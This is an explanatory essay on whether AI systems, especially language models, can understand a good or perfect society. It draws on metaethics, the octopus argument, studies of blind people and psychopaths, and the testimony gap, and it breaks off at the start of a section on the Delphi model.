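# Can an AI system understand what a good or perfect society would be?

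## Facts, values and what it would mean to understand a good society

A description of a society states facts, such as how many people live in it, what they earn and who makes its laws. Calling the same society good, unjust or oppressive is a value judgement. Many philosophers hold that value judgements differ in kind from statements of fact, a view called the fact–value distinction. This view seems to pose a problem for artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems learn from text, films and records of what people do and say. If all of that is fact, a system could apparently learn all of it and still not know which societies are good.

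Whether the worry is justified depends on how values differ from facts, if they do, and on what counts as understanding. Philosophers have argued about the difference since the eighteenth century, and "understand" can refer to several quite different abilities.

### Three invented societies

Societies A, B and C each consist of three groups of equal size, with incomes given in thousands a year. Every group earns 40 in A and 100 in C, while the groups in B earn 90, 60 and 30. A and B hold free elections, but C does not. The average income is 40 in A, 60 in B and 100 in C. The poorest group earns 40 in A, 30 in B and 100 in C.

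Suppose six people study the three societies and accept every figure. They also agree about the consequences, including how long people live in each place, how stable each government is, and what the next fifty years will bring. Each person could still rank the societies differently, because three societies can be ranked in six ways.

| What the person goes by | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Average income | C, B, A |
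| Income of the poorest group | C, A, B |
| Free elections first, then average income | B, A, C |
| Free elections first, then the poorest group | A, B, C |
| Smallest gap between groups first, then free elections | A, C, B |
| Average income, with free elections worth an extra 50 | B, C, A |

In the last row the bonus for elections lifts B to 110 and A to 90, and C stays between them at 100.

More data would not help these six, since they have no factual question left to settle. Actual political disputes usually involve predictions too. Critics of a country like C usually add that rulers whom nobody can vote out end up impoverishing everyone, and evidence can support or undermine that claim. The example leaves out such predictions to isolate the difference in values.

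Suppose C introduced free elections and kept its incomes. None of the six would rank A, B or the old C above the reformed one. So people who cannot agree on a ranking may still agree on an improvement, which is one reason to distinguish a good society from a perfect one. A society is good if it meets some standard or compares well with the alternatives, and perfect only if no possible society would be better. A few comparisons are enough to call the reformed C good, but calling it perfect requires a ranking of every possible society. That ranking may have no top. If higher incomes always count as better, an income of 101 beats 100, 102 beats 101, and so on without end. Whether exactly one perfect society exists is a separate dispute. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, drew a similar distinction for AI, between tying a system to some plausible scheme of human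 values and aligning it with the correct or best one.

Many political philosophers prefer not to start from a picture of a perfect society. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a poll of professional philosophers, reports 32% support for "ideal theory" as a method in political philosophy and 58% for "non-ideal theory". Roughly, ideal theorists first work out what a fully just society would look like, while non-ideal theorists start from the injustices of existing ones.

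### What "values are not facts" can mean

The slogan covers at least three claims, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the others.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume supplied the oldest, which concerns logic. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he remarked that writers on morality begin with "is" and "is not" and then, without warning, connect every sentence with "ought" or "ought not". Because "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume wanted a reason for how it could follow from statements that lack it. In the example, it does not follow from C having the highest average income that we ought to prefer C. It would follow if we added that we ought to prefer whichever society has the highest average income, but that premise contains an "ought" of its own, and anyone who puts elections first will reject it. Hume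 challenged others to justify the step from "is" to "ought", but he did not prove that it was impossible. Logicians have since looked for such a proof.

Hume also argued that values come from our feelings. If you examine a wilful murder from every side, he wrote, you find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, but you don't find vice until you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. He compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his day held to exist in the perceiver. He also argued that a sapling that grows up and kills its parent oak stands in the same relation to it as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. One can accept that no "ought" follows from an "is" and still think Hume was wrong to place vice in the observer's feelings.

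In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "good" stands for something simple that cannot be defined. He tested proposed definitions by substituting them for the word. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", then asking whether it is good to desire to desire something would mean asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, and nobody has anything so complicated in mind. We can also know that something fits the definition and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore thought the same was true of pleasure and every other proposed definition. An economist who defined a good society as one with a high average income would face the same difficulty, because people who care about elections could know that a society has a high average income and still ask whether it is good.

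Critics of this open-question argument reply that a correct definition can surprise us, because we often use a concept without fully understanding its content. Moore's defenders answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), that people who accept a correct analysis come in time to see it as a matter of meaning, whereas no amount of reflection makes "pleasure is good" look like just an explanation of the word "good". Philosophers have debated this for more than a century without reaching a consensus.

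The remaining claim is that observation cannot settle disputes of value. Gilbert Harman, in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), began by conceding that people do test moral principles on cases. The principle that one should always save five lives over one passes when a doctor in an emergency room must choose between saving one badly hurt patient and saving five others, but fails when the doctor could save five by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. Harman also conceded that people can, in a sense, see wrongness. Someone who turns a corner and finds children setting fire to a cat does not need to work out that this is wrong.

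Harman asked what explains such observations. When a physicist notices a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton", the best explanation of that thought includes a proton. When the passer-by thinks "That's wrong", the explanation needs the children, the petrol, the cat and the passer-by's moral upbringing, but not the further fact that the act is wrong. If Harman is right, the reaction is evidence about the passer-by but not about moral facts. The same goes for the reaction of a visitor to C who watches soldiers break up a queue of would-be voters and sees an injustice. Harman also thought ethics differs from mathematics. Nobody perceives numbers either, but physicists rely on mathematics to explain what they observe, and they never seem to rely on purely moral assumptions.

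### The naturalist objection

Some philosophers think Moore and Harman were both wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) defines moral naturalism as the view that moral facts are natural facts, the kind we can learn about through scientific methods, and that they hold independently of anyone's beliefs or attitudes. It calls this one of the most popular views in the field, perhaps the most popular.

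Naturalists answer Moore by comparing goodness to water. The concept of water differs from the concept of H2O, and for most of history a person could sensibly have doubted that water was H2O, even though it was. In the same way, goodness in a society might turn out to be some natural property, perhaps a complicated one to do with human needs, even though the question "but is it good?" still feels open. This view is compatible with Hume's point about logic. "The glass holds H2O" does not by itself entail "the glass holds water" either; one has to add that water is H2O, which chemists discovered by experiment.

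Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed with Harman. His test, set out in lecture notes at MIT OpenCourseWare, is to imagine that the moral fact did not hold and ask whether the observation would still have occurred. For the children not to have wronged the cat, they would have had to be doing something else to it, and Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) suggests petting. Then nobody would have thought "That's wrong", so the wrongness does help to explain the thought. Sturgeon also argued that the movement against slavery in the United States would have grown more slowly if slavery had been a less bad institution. If badness has effects that show up in the historical record, then an AI system that learned enough history would be learning about good and bad societies as well as about people's opinions of them.

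A critic can answer that the test assumes what it needs to show. Burning a cat differs from petting it in cruelty, and the cruelty may do all the explaining while the observer supplies the step from "cruel" to "wrong". (That "cruel" seems to describe and condemn in one breath makes this harder to sort out.)

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth to give a different reply to the comparison with water. Their example can be adapted to the three societies. Suppose people on one planet use "good society" in a way that follows average income, while people on another use it in a way that follows the income of the poorest group. If "good" picked out a property the way "water" picks out a liquid, people on the first planet who say B is better than A and people on the second who say A is better than B would be talking about different things, and both could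 be right. Yet if they met, they would surely be disagreeing, whereas people who used "water" for different liquids would have nothing to argue about once they had compared samples.

*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* defends Aristotelian naturalists with a reply that goes back to Peter Geach. Geach thought that "good" depends on the noun it accompanies, so anyone who knows what knives are for knows what makes a good knife. This helps with societies only if a society also has a purpose, and the six people in the example would probably disagree about that too.

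### Three senses of "understand"

A polling clerk in B has recorded how every citizen ranks the three societies. He can correctly report that a citizen named Maria ranks B first, then A, then C. He has a descriptive grasp of her values, meaning that he can say correctly what a person, a theory or a culture counts as good. But he never learned why she ranks the societies this way, so he can't say where she would place a fourth one with free elections and incomes of 120, 50 and 20. Her sister can, because she knows that Maria puts free elections first and then goes by average income. The new society averages a little over 63, so Maria would place it above B. The sister has a grasp of reasons, meaning that she can say why something is good or bad and work out what follows in a new case.

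A historian of absolute monarchy may have a strong grasp of reasons. She can explain why a courtier of 1680 would have admired C and thought elections vulgar, and predict with some confidence how he would have reacted to a reform that nobody proposed in his lifetime. But she shares none of his beliefs, so she lacks own judgement with respect to his values. Own judgement means holding for oneself that something is good and being guided by it, rather than reporting that others hold it. Hume drew this distinction: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Own judgement can also come before a grasp of reasons. A child who hears that people in C cannot vote may be sincerely outraged without being able to give a single reason.

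The historian has values of her own. Philosophers are split almost evenly on whether anyone could sincerely judge that C is unjust and not be moved by it at all. According to PhilPeople, 41% lean towards internalism about moral motivation, the view that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it, and 39% lean towards externalism, the view that it need not. If internalism is right, a machine that never acts on its moral judgements has not really made any, whereas if externalism is right, it might have made them and not care.

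The three abilities also need different tests. Researchers can check a machine's descriptive grasp against surveys and texts, and its grasp of reasons by giving it unfamiliar cases. Its own judgement is much harder to check, because "C is unjust" reads the same whether the writer believes it or is imitating someone who does.

### Four theories of value, and what a machine would need

How hard it would be for a machine to understand a good society depends on what value judgements are. Moral realists think that some of them are true whatever anyone thinks. C is then better or worse than B as a matter of fact, and the machine would have to find out which. Naturalist realists think this would take evidence about how people fare under different arrangements and the skill to draw conclusions from it, much as in medicine. Moore thought that basic truths about value do not rest on that sort of evidence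 and that people know them by a kind of direct insight. A machine would need the same capacity, which Moore did not describe in a way that an engineer could use to build it. Realism also implies that a machine could be right where its makers are wrong, since everyone who wrote its training texts might have been mistaken.

Constructivists hold that correct value judgements are those that a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement would yield. One such procedure is to look for rules on income and power that no member of the three groups could reasonably reject. To follow it, a machine would need to understand reasons more than it would need to have feelings. Gabriel noted in 2020 that Kantian and contractualist theories, which are close to constructivism, require an agent to understand what a reason is and to put reasons to hypothetical tests. He thought this was well beyond most artificial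 agents of the time and would require an advanced grasp of natural language and an ability to see things from other people's perspectives. Machines have since become very good with language, so we can't assume his judgement applies to today's systems.

For an expressivist, someone who says "C is unjust" is primarily expressing an attitude or a commitment, not describing something. Harman compared moral judgements, on this kind of view, to exclaiming "Alas!" or ordering "Close the door!" A machine without attitudes could then report human values flawlessly without making a value judgement, just as a recording of "Alas!" expresses no grief of its own. Whether a machine could make value judgements therefore depends on what an attitude is. If having one requires feeling, the machine would need feelings, but if a stable disposition to choose and act in a certain way is enough, the requirement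 is considerably easier to meet.

Descriptive understanding would bring a machine closest to understanding a good society if relativism were true. Relativists hold that value judgements are true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint, so "C is a good society" might be true by the standards of C's citizens and false by those of B's. A machine would have to know the standards, apply them correctly and say whose they are. A familiar objection is that the citizens of B and C would then not contradict each other when they seem to disagree about C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Moore made a similar objection in 1912 to the view that "x is good" reports the approval of the speaker or of most people in his society, since my report that I approve and your report that you disapprove can both be true. Expressivists can answer this objection, because two attitudes can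 clash even if neither can be true or false.

Of the 1,719 philosophers who answered the 2020 survey's question on moral realism, 62.07% accept or lean towards realism and 26.12% accept or lean towards anti-realism, according to PhilPeople. A more detailed question let people endorse more than one view. Of the 1,024 who answered it, 31.64% chose naturalist realism, 26.56% non-naturalism, 20.80% constructivism, 10.64% expressivism and 5.27% error theory, the view that moral judgements are meant to state truths but none of them does. Relativism was not among the options.

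Bourget and Chalmers (2023), who ran the survey, report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited completed it, or 23%. Outside the main English-speaking countries they invited only people who publish in English, and they drew no questions from non-Western traditions. They do not claim that majority opinion is a guide to the truth. Respondents leaned towards realism but disagreed about politics, so an AI system that tried to learn the truth about good societies from them would find no consensus. In the survey, 44% favoured egalitarianism, 27% communitarianism and 13% libertarianism.

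### How a language model learns

The AI systems most often in question are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Given a passage of text, the network assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of what actually came next. A huge number of these adjustments produce a base model, which can continue nearly any text plausibly. It will continue a speech by a loyal minister of C with more praise of order, and a letter from an exile with more praise of the vote. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it on examples of the answers they want. They also have people, or other models working from written principles, rate its answers, and they adjust the numbers again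 to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

All of this relies on facts about which words followed which and which answers the raters preferred. Moore's question applies here, since one can always ask whether the top-rated answer is a good one. Gabriel concluded that we cannot work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or already believe, because people may be mistaken, so no amount of human data will make an AI system ethical by itself. Somebody still has to decide whose behaviour and opinions go into the data, and whether to leave out, for example, sociopaths.

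That argument is about justification. It does not show that a machine cannot come to understand values by learning from data. If it did, it would also show that children cannot, because they start from facts as well. They hear adults call things fair and cruel, notice whom the adults scold, and form their own views, which are sometimes better than their parents', even though no valid deduction leads from those facts to those views. But children also feel hunger, pain and affection as they learn, while a language model has little to learn from except words.

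## Learning value words from text without experience or feeling

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only on text, such as a language model, cannot learn what any of the words mean. They made no exception for value words. If they are right, such a model lacks even a descriptive grasp of what people count as a good society, because it has not learned what their words mean.

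### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller define the form of a piece of language as whatever an observer can perceive of it, such as ink marks, sounds or bytes. They define its meaning as a relation between the form and something outside language, the speaker's communicative intent. They write this relation as *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs that each join an expression from *E* to an intent from *I*. Understanding an expression means finding the intent that goes with it, which for "Open the window!" is a wish about an actual window. A learner given only text sees only the expressions in these pairs.

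They illustrated the problem with a story. Two English speakers, here called Ann and Ben, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an old telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that cannot see either island taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how Ben will answer almost anything Ann writes. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and can often replace one another. One day the octopus feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering Ann in Ben's place.

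The octopus handles small talk well, because such messages mostly keep people company and only have to be coherent. Then Ann invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build the catapult or find a fault in it. But it knows that Ben used to praise Ann's messages about ropes and nails, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" Ann may be happy with that reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks, and Ann begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help her, though the bear eats Ann before she notices the failure.

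Bender and Koller thought that listening for longer would not help the octopus, because people keep having new things to say about a changing world and it would need to memorise an infinite number of replies. They also typed Ann's plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

That result was soon outdated. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate, the blogger Gwern Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice about bears from GPT-3, the next model in the series, with some coaxing. The commentary also explains that neither result settles much, because Bender and Koller claimed that a system with access only to form would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, but did not say which one. A model can therefore pass any number of tests without refuting their claim. Critics have asked why a clever enough octopus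 could not learn exactly the pattern that Ben's replies follow, since every test of this kind requires only more words.

So the argument is a poor guide to what a particular model will get wrong. Its strength comes from defining meaning as a link to something outside language. On that definition, it is hard to see how the octopus, which has encountered only language, could acquire the link.

### From "coconut" to "justice"

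The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Nobody could pick out justice that way, but Bender and Koller say that people can also talk about abstract worlds, such as those of bank accounts and computer files. Their argument therefore applies to "justice" if the word has to connect to something beyond other words. Two obvious candidates are the cases to which people apply the word, such as soldiers in society C breaking up a queue of would-be voters, and the outrage of the people in the queue.

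A language model has never seen a queue, but it has read many descriptions of cases with a verdict attached. Bender and Koller discuss something similar in computer code. Suppose a model learns from a huge collection of Java programs, with no record of what they do when run. It would be absurd to expect the model to run one. Colleagues pointed out to them that public Java code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner might pick up some of the meaning of Java from these tests, as long as its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

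In court reports and letters to the editor, writers describe what somebody did and then say whether it was fair, which gives the reader something like unit tests for "unjust". Texts also contain laws, promises, excuses and reasons, which are a large part of what "unjust" applies to, whereas no text contains a coconut. But the same reports also use words such as "soldier", "queue" and "hungry". If the octopus understands none of these, then its understanding of "unjust" depends on words that are just as meaningless to it. By this argument, value words are no harder to learn from text than "coconut", but the problems with learning "coconut" apply to them too.

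Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, think value words are in a better position. On their theory, meaning is a relation between two experiences, one of which picks out the other, as a loud noise signals danger to an animal. The concept of a thing consists of all its relations of this kind. Fairness, for example, is partly impartiality, partly a standard for measuring behaviour, and much else. In a large language model (LLM), pieces of text take the place of experiences, and training builds up the relations between them. This theory doesn't require anyone to intend anything, whereas Bender and Koller's definition depends on intent.

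Pock and colleagues argue that values are "social objects", which exist only through a history of people using and disputing them. A child learns that effort ought to earn a reward, protests "That's unfair!" when it doesn't, and so passes on a slightly different idea of fairness. People settle such things mainly in language, so a learner can follow the process without a body. The researchers even suspect that having a body hinders this learning, since it ties the learner to one set of experiences, whereas a social object belongs to everybody. In their clearest example, they hold that the truth about a person's gender lies in language, and that trying to infer it from someone's appearance does harm.

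Pock and colleagues make a weaker case for extending this to values. They observe that people have done horrible things in the name of good values, and conclude that the ideals in our texts are a better guide than our conduct. But anyone who wants to understand "equality" surely needs to know what people have done in its name. Texts also don't represent everyone. In C, the loyal minister probably published more than the people in the queue. Pock and colleagues acknowledge that cultures with strong oral traditions get lost in the training data, and that a model that mirrors an unjust society will mirror its injustice too.

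They also make fairly modest claims for the models. They say a base model reflects many value systems at once and can help people find out what human values are, while post-training narrows that range towards the developers' values. A base model would then have a broad descriptive grasp of human values. But they do not credit the model with intentions, and they say it fails to give one context priority over another, so it would have no view of its own about C.

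Much of this disagreement depends on how one defines "meaning". Researchers can more easily study how much a learner can pick up from talk about something it has never perceived.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

Hume compared virtue and vice to colours. If people who have never seen a colour can learn about colour from conversation, perhaps a machine that has never felt disapproval can learn about vice from text.

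In a 2025 experiment reported in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job but made no difference to the other or hindered it. A fairy tale book, for example, was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers. The researchers expected blind participants to work out the answers from what each object's makers wanted it to do.

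They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put the objects in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. Forty of the sighted participants served as a reference group. The other sighted participants' answers correlated with this group's average at 0.72, and the blind participants' answers at 0.59. Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to the objects for which colour was useful, by about the same amount. Another 20 people had rated how useful many colours were to each object. Their ratings correlated with the sighted participants' estimates at 0.84 and with the blind participants' at 0.82.

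The explanations differed more than the numbers. One sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

The researchers put the same questions to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates correlated with those of individual people, blind or sighted, at about 0.5, and it too gave more colours to the objects that needed them. It was badly wrong on a few items, especially tape for scrapbooking, to which it gave far more colours than people did. It began its explanation for the instruction manual with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. A sighted person would explain the answer that way, so we can learn little from the explanation about how GPT-4 reached it. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 had something like a theory of why objects have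 colours or drew on its memory of a vast number of descriptions.

Conversation conveys some facts less well than others. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that almost all the sighted participants but only half of the blind ones gave yellow as a common colour for a banana. Yet the blind participants had a good grasp of why objects have the colours they do. Like the sighted participants, they thought that two stop signs would probably share a colour and that two books might well not. Both groups also reasoned in the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power.

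Other studies have found that blind people may know about colours but use that knowledge less than sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants in an experiment accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. A language model might have a similar weakness with values. It might answer that it is unjust for country C to hold no elections, but fail to consider elections when asked to recommend a country to live in.

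The comparison has limits. Blind people have four other senses and talk with people who respond to them. Bender and Koller stress how much children need this interaction, and mention Dutch children who regularly watched German television but did not learn German. Blind people also know from their own lives what it is to be bored or to want somebody's attention, and this understanding of people allowed them to reason about the colours of fairy tale books.

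A system that learns value words from text may lack feelings, and there is some evidence that text captures only part of what people associate with feelings. *Embodied language of emotions* compared the links people made between emotions and the body with estimates from a statistical model of Italian text. The correlation was 0.29 for sighted participants and 0.38 for those blind from birth. That model was far simpler than a current language model, so we can't infer from these figures how well a current one would do.

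### Psychopathy as a test of whether feeling is needed

People with psychopathy grow up among others and learn language in the ordinary way, but they have shallow emotions and feel little guilt or empathy. Many are also manipulative and impulsive. Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with a 20-item checklist, which they score from 0 to 40 using an interview and the person's records. If understanding values requires feeling, people with high scores should understand them poorly.

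The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 on ten psychopaths and ten non-psychopaths, all patients in British secure hospitals. He used a task from research on children, who distinguish from an early age between moral wrongs, such as hitting another child, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They say that talking is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair told his participants short stories about both kinds of act and asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it.

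Blair had expected the psychopaths to treat hitting as merely against the rules. Instead, they treated talking in class as wrong even with permission. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was bad. Blair concluded that they did not distinguish moral wrongs from broken rules, and he suggested that they condemned everything to show how far they had reformed. If so, some of them may have seen the difference and hidden it.

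In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested whether psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They studied 109 prisoners with a wide range of psychopathy scores and a comparison group from outside prison. The researchers told participants that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to pick out the acts that would be wrong even if no rule, convention or law forbade them, so participants could not make a good impression by condemning everything. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some components of the score did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

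The later study deserves more weight because it had a much larger sample and closed the loophole in Blair's. It does not prove that psychopaths understand morality as well as anyone else, since it may have missed a real difference. The new instructions also changed what the task measures, because a man who knows that half of the acts count as moral wrongs can sort them by other people's standards, much as the polling clerk reports Maria's ranking. So the study supports the view that a descriptive grasp can survive a severe lack of feeling. Blair's finding about victims hints that a grasp of reasons may suffer, though ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Neither study could establish whether any of these men personally believed that hitting is wrong.

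A language model may also be a more extreme case than a psychopath. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, and psychopaths feel pain and anger, so they have some idea of what a victim is complaining about.

### Judging without being moved

A prisoner might sort every act correctly as right or wrong, say that hitting people is wrong, and then hit someone because it suits him. Internalists about moral motivation deny that he really judges hitting to be wrong, because he feels no reluctance to do it. The English philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people like this use moral words as if in inverted commas, so when the prisoner says "wrong", he means "what other people call wrong".

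Externalists find the prisoner easy to imagine and see no reason to reinterpret him. The American philosopher David Brink argued that we should believe such an amoralist when he says he agrees with us about what morality requires but doesn't care. Brink thought that if we explain him away, we also avoid the serious question he raises about why anyone should care.

Michael Smith answered Brink in *The Moral Problem* (1994) with a comparison to colour. He imagined a woman, blind from birth, with a device that lets her feel the colour of a surface through her skin. She applies colour words as reliably as anyone, but philosophers still disagree about whether she has fully mastered them. Smith argued that the amoralist's reliable use of "wrong" likewise cannot settle whether the amoralist has mastered that word. The experiments with blind participants weaken this comparison a little, because the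 participants had no such device and still understood a good deal about what colours are for. But those results will not persuade someone who thinks that mastering "yellow" requires the experience of seeing yellow.

Smith also argued for internalism with an example about voting. Suppose a man who plans to vote libertarian loses an argument and decides that he ought to vote for the social democrats. If he is a good person, he will now want to vote for them. Internalists can say that the new judgement brings the new motive with it. Externalists have to say that the new motive comes from a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith found this unattractive because he thought a good person should care directly about things like other people's welfare, not just about doing whatever is right. Externalists reply that there is nothing wrong with wanting to do the right thing, particularly when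 one is unsure what it is. A machine trained to follow its own moral classifications would fit the externalist picture fairly well. If Smith is right, its moral judgements would still guide it, though not in the way they should guide a good person.

### What Moral Twin Earth implies for machines

Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth thought experiment also bears on this dispute. In it, people on two planets use "good" for different things and still seem to disagree. In the original version, from the early 1990s, people on Earth apply moral words according to what has the best consequences, while people on Moral Twin Earth apply them according to certain duties, whatever the consequences. The twins feel guilt slightly more readily than we do and sympathy slightly less readily. Horgan and Timmons asked how a visitor from Earth should translate the twins' "good". They thought our own "good"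 was clearly the right translation, even though the two words are tied to different properties.

Their explanation was that people on both planets use "good" in the same way. They use it to weigh up what to do, to recommend and to criticise, and they normally act accordingly. On this view, the meaning of "good" is determined by its role in guiding action rather than by the property its use happens to follow.

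If that is right, the octopus's problem with "coconut" is that it has never come across one, while its problem with "good" is that it never decides anything by calling it good. It only sends the messages that Ben would have sent. A base model is in much the same position, since it only continues other people's texts. An AI system that carries out tasks for people comes closer, because it chooses between options and sometimes refuses a request because it would be wrong. If that assessment really determines what the system does, "wrong" plays at least part of the role that Horgan and Timmons describe.

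Their argument relies on intuitions about how to translate a language nobody speaks, and Janice Dowell has objected that such intuitions are poor evidence about what words mean. Even if the argument succeeds, people can still report values they do not act on. The historian of absolute monarchy can describe exactly how a courtier's use of "good" guided his decisions without letting it guide hers. The argument adds the condition that a machine's value words must affect what it does if it is to make value judgements of its own. It does not settle whether the machine must also feel something.

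### Moral zombies

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that moral understanding requires feeling. Her 2021 article *Moral zombies* starts from philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to us but have no experiences. A moral zombie would act as a moral agent does but feel nothing. Véliz regards algorithms as functional moral zombies because they can do some of the things that moral agents do without experiencing anything.

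She argues that one has to know from experience what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. Something that feels nothing could still have a list of "values", each with a numerical weight, but it would not value anything on the list. Something that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, so it cannot be responsible for what it does. She concludes that algorithms are not moral agents.

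Véliz's argument need not require experience of the specific thing being judged. People understand that torture is terrible without having been tortured, and a man can see why a society should provide good care in childbirth. Véliz can answer that they have all felt pain of some kind and can reason from that, while a system that had never felt anything would have no starting point. This seems reasonable, and it also explains why the psychopathy studies do not refute her, since psychopaths have felt pain too.

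People still dispute what such a system would miss. It could learn that hungry people suffer, can think of little else, and will take great risks to end their suffering. It could then infer that a famine counts against a government more heavily than a shortage of perfume does. The blind participants worked out the colours of unfamiliar objects in a similar way, though they had other experiences to draw on. But the system's grasp of reasons might be incomplete in one respect. It could say that pain is a reason to help, and predict who will treat it as one, without knowing what about pain makes it a reason.

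Véliz's argument is strongest against the claim that an AI system can make value judgements of its own. Even there, it assumes that valuing requires feeling, which philosophers who think a stable disposition to choose is enough will not accept. It also assumes that the algorithms in question have no experiences. A system that did have them would not be a moral zombie, and the argument would give no reason to deny that it could value things.

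Some philosophers accept her conclusion that AI systems are not moral agents, but think it matters less than it appears to. The University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025) describes the view of one of them, Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu. She thinks AI systems can still approximate the sensitivity to context that Kant's ethics requires, and compares them to children who learn honesty by copying honest adults. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because we expect children to become moral agents eventually. But it does fit if people want a machine to behave well whether or not it intends to.

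### The testimony gap

According to a recent argument, when a language model writes "C is an unjust society", the sentence by itself gives a reader no reason to believe it. The argument's defenders, who build on the work of the American philosopher Robert Brandom, call this problem the "testimony gap".

Brandom regards an assertion as a kind of commitment. Someone who says that a pipe is made of copper has to accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and be ready to give reasons if asked. The commitment also extends to action. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not really understood what he said. If assertions are commitments, only someone who can answer for a commitment can make an assertion. Most philosophers who write about the ethics of AI deny that machines can be responsible for anything, some because they think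 we cannot make sense of a machine feeling remorse or undergoing punishment. If machines cannot be responsible, they cannot assert anything, and what they print is not testimony.

Defenders of the argument know that people often learn things from machines. They compare a machine to a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, its squawk is good evidence that something red is nearby, just as a thermometer reading is good evidence of the temperature. But somebody has to vouch for the parrot or the thermometer and take the blame if it is wrong. We usually don't notice this because an engineer, a manufacturer or a regulator has already vouched for the machine.

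The parrot is not a very good model of current AI systems, though. By Brandom's own standard, the parrot does not understand "red" because it cannot say what follows from something being red or what would rule it out. A language model that has written "C is unjust" can go on to write that C's rulers owe their citizens a vote, and it can withdraw the claim if a reader shows that it conflicts with an earlier one, though it may do this imperfectly, as people do. If the defenders are right, it still cannot take responsibility for its claims. They also claim that a machine's output has no conceptual content, which would rule out understanding in all three senses. That conclusion does not seem to follow from the premise about responsibility, unless one already agrees with Brandom that having concepts requires taking part in the practice of holding one another to account.

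The weaker conclusion, about testimony, is more plausible, and vouching for claims about values is particularly difficult. An engineer can check a thermometer against other thermometers. If a model predicts how Maria would rank a new society, a researcher can ask Maria, and after enough correct predictions can reasonably vouch for the model's descriptive grasp. Nobody can check "C is unjust" in a comparable way. To vouch for that sentence, a person would have to decide whether C is unjust, and the reader could then rely on that person instead of the model.

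A reader can also learn from the model without trusting it. The model might output the argument that C's rulers justify their power by the prosperity they bring, and that the same justification would oblige them to step down in a recession. The reader can judge that argument on its merits. Many philosophers think we should be reluctant to take moral conclusions on trust, even from other people, and should try to see the reasons for ourselves. If they are right, the gap matters less in ethics than in medicine, where patients often have to take a diagnosis on trust. It matters most when an official in B rejects someone's benefit claim because a model labelled it unfair, and nobody in the office is prepared to defend that label.

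## Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI opened a website where anyone could type in an act and get a verdict on it. For "ignoring a phone call from my friend", the verdict was "It's rude." The verdicts came from Delphi, a language model that researchers had built to find out how much everyday morality a machine could learn from examples. Delphi is old for an AI system, but its developers published the examples from which it learned to use words like "rude" and "cruel", so we can examine them.

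### How Delphi learned

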